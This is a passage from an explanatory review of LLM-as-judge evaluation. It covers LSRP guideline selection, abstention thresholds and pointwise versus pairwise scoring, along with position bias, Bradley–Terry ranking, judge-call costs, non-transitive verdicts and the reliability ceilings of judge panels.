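LSRP pairs a small model on the user's device, which can read private data, with a large cloud model, which cannot. The cloud model writes a short guideline for the task, and the small model follows it to write a personalized answer. LSRP uses earlier judgments to choose one of four guideline styles, such as step-by-step instructions or looser encouragement.

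To prepare the system, the researchers create synthetic users with invented personal data and tasks. For each one, the cloud model writes a guideline in each of four styles, and the small model turns each guideline into an answer. Each answer's score combines an LLM judge's relevance score, the share of the user's data that the answer mentions, and a measure of fluency, and the system stores the winning style. For a real user, the device finds the most similar synthetic users and takes a vote among their winning styles, so the judge never sees the real user's task or answer.

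LSRP also uses the scores for training. The cloud model writes two guidelines for one task, the small model answers with each, and the guideline that led to the better answer becomes the preferred example. The cloud model then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization, which makes preferred texts more likely than rejected ones.

The gains were small. Average relevance, given a final score from 0 to 10 by GPT-4o, was 0.12 to 0.25 points higher than with the same arrangement using a single general guideline prompt, across two datasets and two families of models. The system also optimised for judged relevance, among other things, so the result does not show that people would notice a difference.

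### Predicting whether an answer will be reliable

A system that can predict its own errors can decline a question or send it to a stronger model. The right threshold depends on how bad an error is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is better than abstaining only if p is above 0.8.

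Models do not reliably apply such a rule themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three sets of questions until abstaining was often the better choice, but the models kept answering almost every question. This is a reason to let separate code decide whether to answer or abstain.

Shen and Kejriwal built a separate rule to decide whether a model should answer multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning. They count it as a mistake both to answer when the model will be wrong and to abstain when it would have been right. Their rule is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs are the question, the options and the answering model's confidence in each option, so the model has to process the question first. A rule that used the question alone could avoid that step, but Shen and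 Kejriwal did not test one.

The classifier learned from the confidence scores of RoBERTa, an older language model, on equal numbers of normal questions and altered ones that had no right answer. Each altered question had either been swapped for an unrelated one or had its correct option replaced with a wrong one. On normal questions from four benchmarks, the version trained on swapped questions let RoBERTa answer 78% to 96% of those it would get right and stopped it from answering 53% to 68% of those it would get wrong.

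The same version of the rule worked much less well on another model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, although Shen and Kejriwal describe it as generalising well. It let the model answer 76% to 95% of the questions it would get right, but held back only 5% to 23% of those it would get wrong. A builder who changes the answering model should therefore test the decision rule again. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that new tasks and prompts can make a once reliable confidence score misleading.

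A threshold that just meets the target error rate on a small labelled sample may also have done so by luck. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied yes/no decisions, such as whether to block an input, in systems that take a cautious default action when unsure. Across six datasets, simple ways of choosing the threshold exceeded the target risk in about half of the settings. A method called Learn Then Test, which allows for sampling error, exceeded it in 7.8% of settings, but it made the system take the default action more often.

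### Calls and waiting time

Reporting the quality of finished answers takes one judge call per answer, and no user has to wait for it. A priori use can add many more calls, or move them to before the user arrives. The counts below follow the set-ups described above and exclude extra calls to check for position bias.

| Use | Judge calls | Extra waiting for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting quality after generation | 1 per answer | None |
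| Choosing the best of ten, scored separately | 10 | One round of calls, which can run in parallel |
| Choosing the best of ten by comparing all pairs | 45 | One round of calls, which can run in parallel |
| Step-level search with ten candidates | Up to about 450 | Up to about ten rounds, with generation paused during each |
| Critique and revision | Up to 9 critiques, then 45 comparisons | Up to nine rounds, each followed by a revision |
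| Training reward | 16 per prompt in each pass through the data | None once the model is in service |
| Stored judgments (LSRP) | 4 per synthetic user, plus those for training | 0.03 to 0.19 seconds to look up a style |
| Shen and Kejriwal's classifier | None | The answering model's first pass and a quick classification |

LSRP takes about 1.19 seconds per request, mostly for generation. Training requires the most judge calls in advance. Gunjal and colleagues had about 20,000 prompts in each field, so one pass with 16 answers per prompt requires about 320,000 judge calls. If the judge checks each of the 7 to 20 criteria in a separate call, that becomes 2.2 to 6.4 million. Choosing the best of ten separately scored answers reaches 320,000 calls after 32,000 requests, so a busy service may need fewer judge calls if it trains the generator once.

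## Absolute and relative scoring: how each works and what it costs

In every use described so far, the judge either scores answers one at a time or compares them. An absolute (pointwise) score of 4 is meant to indicate the same quality for any answer, whereas a relative (pairwise or listwise) verdict describes only how the answers in the prompt compare with each other. The choice affects the number of judge calls, the errors to expect and what can be concluded from the result.

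### Pointwise scoring

In absolute scoring, the builder writes a rubric, picks a scale and calls the judge once per answer. A system's result is its pass rate on a pass/fail scale, and usually its average score on a numerical scale. Neither result depends on the other systems in the test.

Judges use far fewer grades than a fine scale offers. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 answers as pass/fail, from 1 to 5 and from 0 to 100. On the 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and 75% to nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five. The paper measures a scale's real resolution as 1 divided by the probability that two random answers get the same score, so a judge that used ten grades equally often would have a resolution of 10. The measured resolution was 7 to 10 for the 0–100 scale,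 3.3 to 4.2 for the 1–5 scale and about 2 for pass/fail.

The 0–100 scale therefore had only two to three times the resolution of the 1–5 scale, despite having about twenty times as many points. Lower resolution makes it harder to choose between answers. Pass/fail scoring left the top score tied on 77% to 78% of prompts, compared with 40% to 47% for 0–100. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning and under deterministic decoding. An expected score computed from token probabilities would break many of the ties.

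### Pairwise scoring in both orders

Because of position bias, a careful pairwise evaluation asks about each pair twice:

1. The judge compares answers X and Y, with X first.
2. The judge compares them again, with Y first.
3. If both verdicts favour the same answer, that answer wins.
4. If the verdicts disagree, a rule fixed in advance settles the result.

When the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, the usual rule is to record a tie, which Li and colleagues trace to Zheng and colleagues (2023). Guan and Du instead pick the winner at random, which suits a knockout tournament because one answer has to advance. A builder with access to token probabilities can average the judge's preference over the two orders. A single call with the order chosen at random takes the least compute. Over many prompts, this gives neither system an advantage, but any single verdict may still be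 due to position.

Running both orders also allows a builder to measure the bias. Gondara and colleagues use verdicts from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is the judge's preference for a candidate and b its preference for the first position, then:

verdict with the candidate first = q + b

verdict with the candidate second = −q + b

Verdicts of +2 and 0 give q = 1 and b = 1, so the judge prefers the candidate but also favours the first position. On identical inputs, two judges had an average b of −0.33, favouring the second position, and the third averaged +0.89, favouring the first. When the third judge compared an answer with itself, it declared a tie only 42% of the time.

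In the same study's small tournaments, which didn't use swapping, the answer listed earlier always came first in the prompt. Listing order had almost nothing to do with quality, so with four answers, each should have won about 25% of the time. But one judge picked the last-listed answer in 45% of cases, and another picked the first-listed in 68%.

Swapping the order of two answers cannot recover a preference if the judge always chooses whichever comes first, because every pair then ends in a tie. *PsychePass* (2026), a benchmark of language models as therapists, found in pilot tests that swapping did not remove enough of the position bias, so it cut the two conversations into stages and alternated which model's stage came first.

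### A fixed baseline, or a whole list at once

Comparing every pair of systems soon becomes expensive, so popular benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard score each system by its win rate against one fixed baseline.

Listwise ranking puts all the answers to a prompt into a single call. A ranking of ten answers gives a verdict on 45 pairs, and the verdicts within one list cannot contradict each other. But the prompt is long, and position affects the verdicts here too. A builder can try both orders of a pair, but ten answers have more than 3.6 million orders, so the builder can only shuffle the list and perhaps repeat the call.

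In a simulation in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), listwise ranking reached a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true order and used the equivalent of about 1,500 calls. Repeated pairwise comparison reached 0.92 and used 12,000. The simulation shows how much information a list can carry, but not whether a real judge reads ten long answers as carefully as two.

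### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest way to rank systems is by win rate, with a tie counted as half a win. This is fair if all the systems face the same opponents. If they don't, a system may have a high win rate only because it met weak opponents.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system a strength β. The probability that system i beats system j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

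P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_i − β_j)))

Turned round, the formula converts a win rate p into a gap:

β_i − β_j = ln(p / (1 − p))

If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, the gap between their scores is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10, which is 191 points on the Elo scale used in chess. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is 2.20, and the model predicts that A will beat C in 90% of comparisons. A builder can therefore estimate the result for a pair that the judge never compared.

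With more than two systems, the observed win rates rarely fit together exactly, so the builder looks for the strengths that make all the verdicts together most probable. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks research proposals in this way, writes s for exp(β) and repeats one update until the values settle:

new s_i = w_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (s_i + s_j)]

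Here w_i is the number of wins for i, and n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. Once the values converge, the model predicts the same number of wins for each system as that system had. If the judge has compared every pair equally often, the model ranks the systems in the same order as win rate does and adds only the size of the gaps between them.

The fit can also account for position by adding a constant δ to the gap whenever i comes first. The fit estimates δ, the advantage of coming first, along with the strengths. In *OSCAR* (2026), a fit to verdicts on the MT-Bench questions ranked Anthropic's Claude v1 first when it left out position. Including position moved GPT-4 to first, matching the human votes.

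### What it costs to compare ten systems

Suppose a team wants to compare ten systems on 500 prompts. The token figures below assume 400 tokens for each answer and another 300 for the question and instructions.

| Procedure | Calculation | Judge calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise, one order | 500 | 500 | 2.2 million |
| Pointwise | 10 × 500 | 5,000 | 3.5 million |
| One of the ten as baseline, both orders | 9 × 500 × 2 | 9,000 | 9.9 million |
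| All pairs, both orders | 45 × 500 × 2 | 45,000 | 49.5 million |

Listwise ranking uses a tenth as many calls as pointwise scoring but more than half as many input tokens, because the judge still reads every answer. Comparing all pairs uses nine times as many calls and 14 times as many input tokens as pointwise scoring.

The difference grows with the number of systems. An eleventh system adds 500 calls to a pointwise evaluation, 1,000 to a baseline evaluation and 10,000 to a comparison of all pairs.

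### Comparing fewer pairs

Several methods avoid comparing all 45 pairs by inferring some results from others. Merge sort, a standard sorting procedure, orders ten systems with at most 25 matches, or 25,000 calls if each match covers 500 prompts in both orders. It assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C. A wrong result can therefore misplace several systems, and merge sort does not recheck earlier results.

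A Swiss tournament, also borrowed from chess, pairs systems with similar records in each round. Four rounds with ten systems take 20 matches, or 20,000 calls. *PsychePass* reports that a four-round tournament gave nearly the same ranking as comparing all pairs, at about half the cost. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for humour, also pairs models of similar strength, preferring pairs that have met least often. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the matches, so the final ranking does not depend on the provisional scores used for pairing. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a tournament for candidate answers. It places the candidates in a ring in random order, compares neighbours, and then compares every candidate with the few that did best.

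Adaptive methods choose each comparison by how much information it is likely to add. If a team only needs the three best systems, comparisons between the ninth and tenth are wasted, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) concentrates on pairs near the cut-off. The danger is that the team chooses what to measure next based on early results, including lucky ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies rankings that combine human votes with a judge's verdicts. It proves that, under realistic conditions, the stated uncertainty is valid only if some comparisons are chosen at random, however good the judge is.

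### Absolute scores drift

A pointwise score has meaning only if the judge applies the scale consistently. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the scale. GPT-5-mini graded the same answers on 13 scales, and the researchers converted every score to a 0–100 range. On Arena-Hard, the average was 97.4 with a 0–5 scale, 93.3 with 0–10 and 88.3 with an odd scale from 0.3 to 0.7. Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0–5 scale. A team that changes its scale mid-project could mistake such a shift for a change in quality.

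A new model version can have a larger effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average fell by 133 points while the correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, so someone who checked only the correlation would have missed the change. Paraphrasing the rubric also changed which judges were strictest on English essays.

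The remedy is to keep a fixed set of answers and have both versions of the judge score it. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied, each with at least 86% probability. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays. Subtracting the average difference corrects the overall level, but it may not correct every score. Compared with human graders, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of four sets of English essays.

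### Relative verdicts can form cycles

Pairwise verdicts avoid a drifting scale, but they may be non-transitive, in which case no ranking is consistent with all of them. For example, a judge may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for completeness.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens using 20 models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. Two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, each compared every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the token probabilities into one preference. They then counted the instructions on which the three preferences within a trio of models contradicted each other, for four such trios.

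With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, preferences among three models formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% for every trio. Position bias explains much of this. Swapping the order of the responses reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles where swapping reversed nothing, so its preferences themselves were sometimes inconsistent.

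Compared with a random order, swapping reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% for the stronger judge but made them slightly more common for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Allowing ties also increased non-transitive cases.

Ties can produce another kind of contradiction, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts both this and cycles as inconsistencies. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, about 15% of small groups of answers contained one or the other, and most cases involved ties. That figure probably overstates the problem, because if a tie means that the difference is too small to notice, two such differences can easily add up to a noticeable one.

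The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. All three systems win half their comparisons, so the model gives them equal strengths and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for a three-way tie. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) attributes this limit to the model having only 9 free strengths to describe the 45 win rates among ten systems.

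A builder should therefore look for cycles before fitting the model. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend a measure from classical statistics, the coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T is the number of trios that form a cycle, and T_max is the maximum possible. Ten systems form 120 trios, of which at most 40 can be cycles, so six cycles give ζ = 0.85. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would average 30 cycles and a ζ of 0.25, not 0.

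The coefficient needs no human labels, but a judge that always picked the longer answer could get a perfect score. It also doesn't show whether a second run would give the same ranking. When Pokharel and colleagues had three models rank homeless households and emergency patients by priority, a Llama model had the fewest cycles within a run, while a Qwen model gave the most similar rankings between runs.

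Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that cycles do little harm because inconsistent verdicts are concentrated in pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake hardly affects the ranking. In their simulation and on two sets of human-rated texts, consistency measures correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the final ranking. Results from Xu and colleagues partly support this, since they found no cycles between whole models once they averaged over all the instructions.

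### The choice of baseline changes the ranking

Smaller inconsistencies remained even where preferences did not form a full cycle. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, rated its own answers equal to GPT-4o's and preferred GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's in 68% of cases. It should then also have preferred its own answers to Claude's in 68% of cases, but it did so in 72%. Such differences matter when every model is scored against the same baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only four models kept the same rank throughout.

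Comparing all pairs of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking. With a correction for answer length, Kendall's τ rose from 0.82 to 0.86. For 20 models, that means 13 pairs in the wrong order instead of 17, but comparing all pairs takes about ten times as many comparisons.

Choosing a better baseline can improve the ranking with far fewer calls than comparing all pairs. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as baselines on 750 Arena-Hard prompts. Judging each pair of answers in only one order took 16,500 calls with a single baseline and 173,250 with all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking based on OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, had a τ of 0.82 with the all-pairs ranking, while the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-range model, had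 a τ of 0.96.

The strongest model was a poor baseline because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When A and B both lose to the baseline, the verdicts don't show which of them is better. Very weak baselines are also poor, because A and B both win too often. The average baseline matched the human ranking almost as well as comparing all pairs did, with a τ of 0.48 compared with 0.50.

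Telling two similar systems apart still takes many prompts. Suppose the baseline comparisons favour one system on 55% of the prompts where the two systems' results differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a team would need roughly 1,000 to 1,400 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. They also found that a trial on ten prompts was enough to identify the least useful baselines.

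### Matching the form to the question

A release threshold requires an absolute judgment. A system that wins 90% of its comparisons may only have beaten bad answers. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons doesn't solve this, because adding the same amount to every strength leaves all the model's predictions unchanged. The guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* makes a similar point about faithfulness to a source and policy violations. An answer can be more faithful than its rival and still contain an invented fact.

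A team needs to check the threshold against human grades. At a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap judges in Sunkavalli's study failed 56% of all the essays when human graders had passed them. Correcting the judge's average with 100 human-graded essays reduced this share to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that human graders had failed. A team that prefers pairwise verdicts can use an answer that people have rated as just acceptable as the threshold, and compare every other answer with it.

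Absolute and relative scoring can both produce a ranking, so the choice depends on cost and on which is more reliable for the task. If the only question is whether a new version is better than the old one, the old version is the natural baseline, and 500 prompts need 1,000 calls. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are no more than three systems, since using an outside baseline would need just as many calls.

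Tracking quality over time requires a fixed measure. With pointwise scoring, the team must keep the judge version, prompt and scale the same, and re-score a fixed set of answers whenever one of these three has to change. With pairwise scoring, the team can store a baseline's answers and compare each new release with them, but the judge must still stay the same. The baseline also becomes less useful as the system improves. An increase of 0.72 in Bradley–Terry strength raises a win rate of 50% to 67%, but it raises a win rate of 95% only to 97.5%, which is hard to detect with 500 prompts. Before the win rate gets that high, the team should choose a stronger baseline and compare several releases with both baselines, so that the old and new results can be placed on one scale.

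## Which scoring form is more reliable: the experiments

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that an irrelevant change, such as a more assertive tone, reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute ones. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that judges agreed much more closely about which systems were better when they compared answers than when they scored them. Both findings can be true, because judges may agree with one another and still all favour the same tone.

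### How an irrelevant change affects each form

Tripathi and colleagues call an evaluation "distracted" when a feature unrelated to the stated criterion changes the verdict. They tested three such features: an assertive tone, needlessly complex wording and flattery. The judges were the open models Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B. For absolute scoring, the researchers computed an expected score, the average of the possible scores from 1 to 7 weighted by the judge's token probabilities. For pairwise scoring, they showed each judge every pair in both orders and combined the two results.

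The main test used existing answers to the MT-Bench questions:

1. The judge evaluates two answers, and the researchers record which one it prefers.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrites the losing answer to add one of the three features, with instructions to leave all facts and errors as they are.
3. The judge evaluates the pair again.
4. If the rewritten answer now wins, the researchers count a flip.

Each of the three features flipped 35% to 36% of pairwise preferences and 9% to 10% of absolute ones. Larger judges were no more resistant than smaller ones. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate, flipping 42.5% of its pairwise preferences when one answer was made more assertive.

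This test does not show that the new verdicts were wrong. The questions are open-ended, and some of the answers came from weak 2023 models, so o3-mini may have made the answers clearer as well as more assertive. Tripathi and colleagues do not report a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how much of the effect came from rewriting alone.

The second test controlled quality more tightly. It used 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting rules, such as a set number of paragraphs or a required keyword, so a program could check whether an answer complied. The judges had to assess only compliance. When both answers followed every rule and differed only in style, the right verdict was a tie. Absolute scores tied in 85% to 93% of these cases. Pairwise judges could also declare a tie, but did so in only 2% to 7% of them.

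Ranking three answers at once has a related weakness, since replacing one answer can reverse the judge's order of the other two. When Tripathi and colleagues tested this, two Llama 3 judges reversed the order in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and on where the replaced answer stood.

### Robust scores or insensitive ones?

Absolute scores may resist a change of tone because the scale is coarse. If a judge gives nearly every decent answer a 6, neither a new tone nor a small improvement will change the score. The high tie rate makes this plausible. Expected scores are rarely exactly equal, so the researchers may have rounded them, or the judges may have put almost all their probability on a single score. Either would hide small changes.

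Tripathi and colleagues checked whether absolute scoring could still detect real faults. They created answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules and made a more assertive version of each. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B then judged these answers against one that followed all the rules. When the tone was unchanged, both scoring forms identified the better answer, especially when the worse answer broke several rules. When the worse answer was also assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply if it broke one or two rules, while absolute accuracy stayed about the same.

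In this test, absolute scoring was sensitive to the fault and not to the tone. But breaking one of three explicit rules is a large fault on a seven-point scale, so the result is weak evidence about how absolute scoring handles two good answers that differ more subtly. Two other studies found that absolute scores can miss such differences.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges of recorded speech. One of them, SQ-LLM, gave louder and normal recordings the same average score, yet preferred the louder recording in 59% of pairs. The absolute scores seemed free of bias only because the scale was too coarse to register the judge's preference. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) changed how strongly a model's answers emphasised certain values. Pairwise judges detected the change, with win rates of 55% to 65%. When answers were scored from 0 to 10,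 the strength of the change explained less than 3% of the variation in scores.

Comparisons are also less accurate when the difference in quality is small. In Landesberg's matched-pair test, the pairwise judge caught many differences that separate scores had missed, but it was right on 66% of pairs with a small quality gap and 94% of pairs with a large one.

A stable ranking may also be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench to sound more assertive. The models rose sharply in the pairwise ranking and moved less in the absolute one. But the absolute ranking was probably poor to begin with, since it had placed GPT-4 among the bottom three, while human voters put it first on the same benchmark.

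### Why more questions cannot remove disagreement between judges

Anand used 350,000 judgments to measure where the variation in absolute scores comes from. In the main study, 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt set-ups each, answered questions from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. A slightly different group of systems answered a fourth set of questions, selected because systems' scores on them differed widely. Nine judges each scored every answer three times, from 0 to 5.

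The analysis treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + system + question + judge + (system × question) + (system × judge) + (question × judge) + (system × question × judge) + run-to-run noise

The system term is what the benchmark should measure. The question term reflects how hard a question is, and the judge term reflects how strict a judge is. Both cancel out when the same judges score every system on the same questions. The system × judge term remains, because it reflects how much higher a judge scores one particular system than the judge's general leniency would explain.

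Suppose a judge likes one system's manner and gives it an extra 0.3 points on every question. After 30 questions, the system's average is 0.3 too high, and after 3,000 questions it still is. Only other judges, who don't share the preference, can dilute it. The formula for the error in comparing systems shows the same thing:

error variance = σ²_sq / n_q + σ²_sj / n_j + σ²_sqj / (n_q × n_j) + σ²_e / (n_q × n_j × n_r)

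Each σ² is the variance of one term, with subscripts s for system, q for question, j for judge and e for noise. The numbers of questions, judges and runs are n_q, n_j and n_r. Adding questions shrinks every part of the error except σ²_sj / n_j, which shrinks only as judges are added.

Reliability is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between systems:

reliability = σ²_s / (σ²_s + error variance)

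With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, only the system × judge term remains in the error, so reliability cannot exceed this ceiling:

ceiling = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

For example, if σ²_s is 0.06, σ²_sj is 0.04 and σ²_sq is 0.30, and we ignore the last two parts of the error, the ceiling for one judge is 0.06 / 0.10, or 0.60. With 30 questions, reliability is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 0.55. Using 300 questions raises it only to 0.59. Adding a second judge and keeping the original 30 questions raises it to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.01), or 0.67, which is above the ceiling for one judge.

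A common convention is to require a reliability of at least 0.8. Anand treats the six current models as the main panel and reports all nine judges for comparison, because the other three are a deliberately weak model, an old model and a second copy of one judge served by another provider.

| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, from the nine | Judges needed for 0.8, from the six |
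|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Set selected to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 questions and three runs. Every single-judge design has a ceiling, which depends on the questions, the judges the builder would consider using, and how different the systems are. Among ten current leading models, differences between systems made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four question sets.

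### A better rubric, or a comparison

The ceilings in the table come from a general rubric applied to every benchmark. Anand also tested MT-Bench's own set-up, which has a more specific prompt, a 1–10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges, this set-up raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and reduced the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. Because the prompt, scale and reference answers changed together, we can't tell which of them helped.

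Pairwise scoring raised the ceiling further. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. After Anand removed incomplete data, 11 systems and 19 questions remained, and the ceiling was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). The judges therefore barely disagreed about which systems beat the baseline more often.

The gap between the two forms may be smaller than these figures suggest. The pairwise test had only 11 systems, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, and judges agree easily on differences that large. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on which answer came first, and the lower of the two confidence limits that Anand reports was 0.824. Anand argues that even this limit exceeds every ceiling measured for absolute scores, but that holds only for the nine-judge figures.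 The six current judges reached 0.829 to 0.929 on three of the question sets. The pairwise test also used a different panel of judges, which may explain part of the gain.

Comparing answers also introduced position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, and for one system the difference was 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate results was 7.0 points, so an evaluation that always puts the new system first could show an improvement of typical size even if the new system is no better.

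Comparison can do worse than scoring if the order of the answers is not balanced. Gondara and colleagues had three judges evaluate sets of about four answers and checked how often each judge's favourite was also the answer with the highest earlier GPT-4 score. The two matched for 54% to 62% of prompts when the judges scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and for 38% to 54% when they compared every pair in only one order. A random choice would have matched for 36%. The reference may have favoured scoring a little, since it also consisted of scores.

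Both forms need a large sample. With one judge and balanced orders, Anand estimates that two systems' win rates on 500 questions must differ by about 10 points to be distinguishable from error. About 70% of the 53 published improvements in Anand's sample were smaller than the detectable difference for their benchmark's size. Absolute scores have the same problem. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements in the sample were smaller than 0.54 points on a 0–5 scale, the smallest difference a single judge could reliably detect with the benchmark's 80 questions.

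### Judges can agree because they share a bias

A high ceiling means that judges rank systems alike, but their ranking may still differ from people's. If every judge favours assertive answers, the analysis counts the advantage they all give an assertive system as a real difference between systems, and reliability goes up. Judges that compare answers can therefore be highly reliable in Anand's sense and still be easily distracted in the tests by Tripathi and colleagues.

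Anand's data show signs of shared preferences. On the public benchmarks, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variation between systems in absolute scores. In a separate analysis of summaries that three experts had also rated, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised Kendall's τ with the experts' ranking only from 0.60 to 0.71. The larger panel was still poor at identifying the experts' three best systems.

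Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, found an even wider gap between agreement among judges and agreement with experts. Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful message, as an alternative to removing the message. Twelve open models judged such replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability, using three kinds of prompt. When comparing the coherence of two replies to the same message, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither had one above 0.21 with the experts.

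The same study compared the two scoring forms. The researchers converted each judge's absolute scores into pairwise verdicts, counting equal scores as ties. They then measured how well these verdicts and the judge's direct comparisons matched the experts' judgments. Across all models, prompts and qualities, they found no significant difference in agreement with the experts, whether the two replies answered the same message (p = 0.073) or different ones (p = 0.188).

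The results behind this average varied widely. Four of the models gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 set-ups, so their scores could not distinguish any replies. Where scores did vary, they sometimes agreed with the experts more than direct comparisons did. On coherence, Qwen2.5 72B reached a kappa of 0.35 with the experts when scoring replies and 0.25 when comparing them directly. The way the researchers built the reference may have favoured scoring. The experts had rated each reply separately, and their ratings tied on about half of the pairs of replies to the same message. A pairwise judge that rarely declares a tie would disagree with the reference on many of those pairs, even if it had noticed a real difference.

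### When a judge's scores and comparisons disagree

In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's scores contradict its own comparisons, using 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. They counted two kinds of contradiction. In a reversal, the answer with the lower score wins the comparison. In a mismatch over ties, two answers get the same score but the judge prefers one, or they get different scores but tie when compared.

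With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the contradiction rate was 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o, 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Llama 3.2 3B. Many of these contradictions may be due to the coarse scale. If a judge rates two good answers 4 and then prefers the more complete one, the study counts a contradiction even though the verdicts are compatible. Using a 100-point scale and expected scores lowered the rate to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B but only to 23% for GPT-4o, so most of the contradictions remained.

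A judge may also give different verdicts when it repeats the same task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 29 tasks, each with two answers. Each judge compared the two answers to each task 50 times and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The test was deliberately hard because all the answers were good, with average scores of about 9.3 and 9.4.

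On average, 13.6% of a judge's pairwise verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict. For each judge, this rate was 6% or less on at least half the tasks, but it was above 20% on 8 of the 29. It took a majority vote over 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Random sampling and changes in the order of the answers could both have contributed to the differences between runs. With sampling turned off, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

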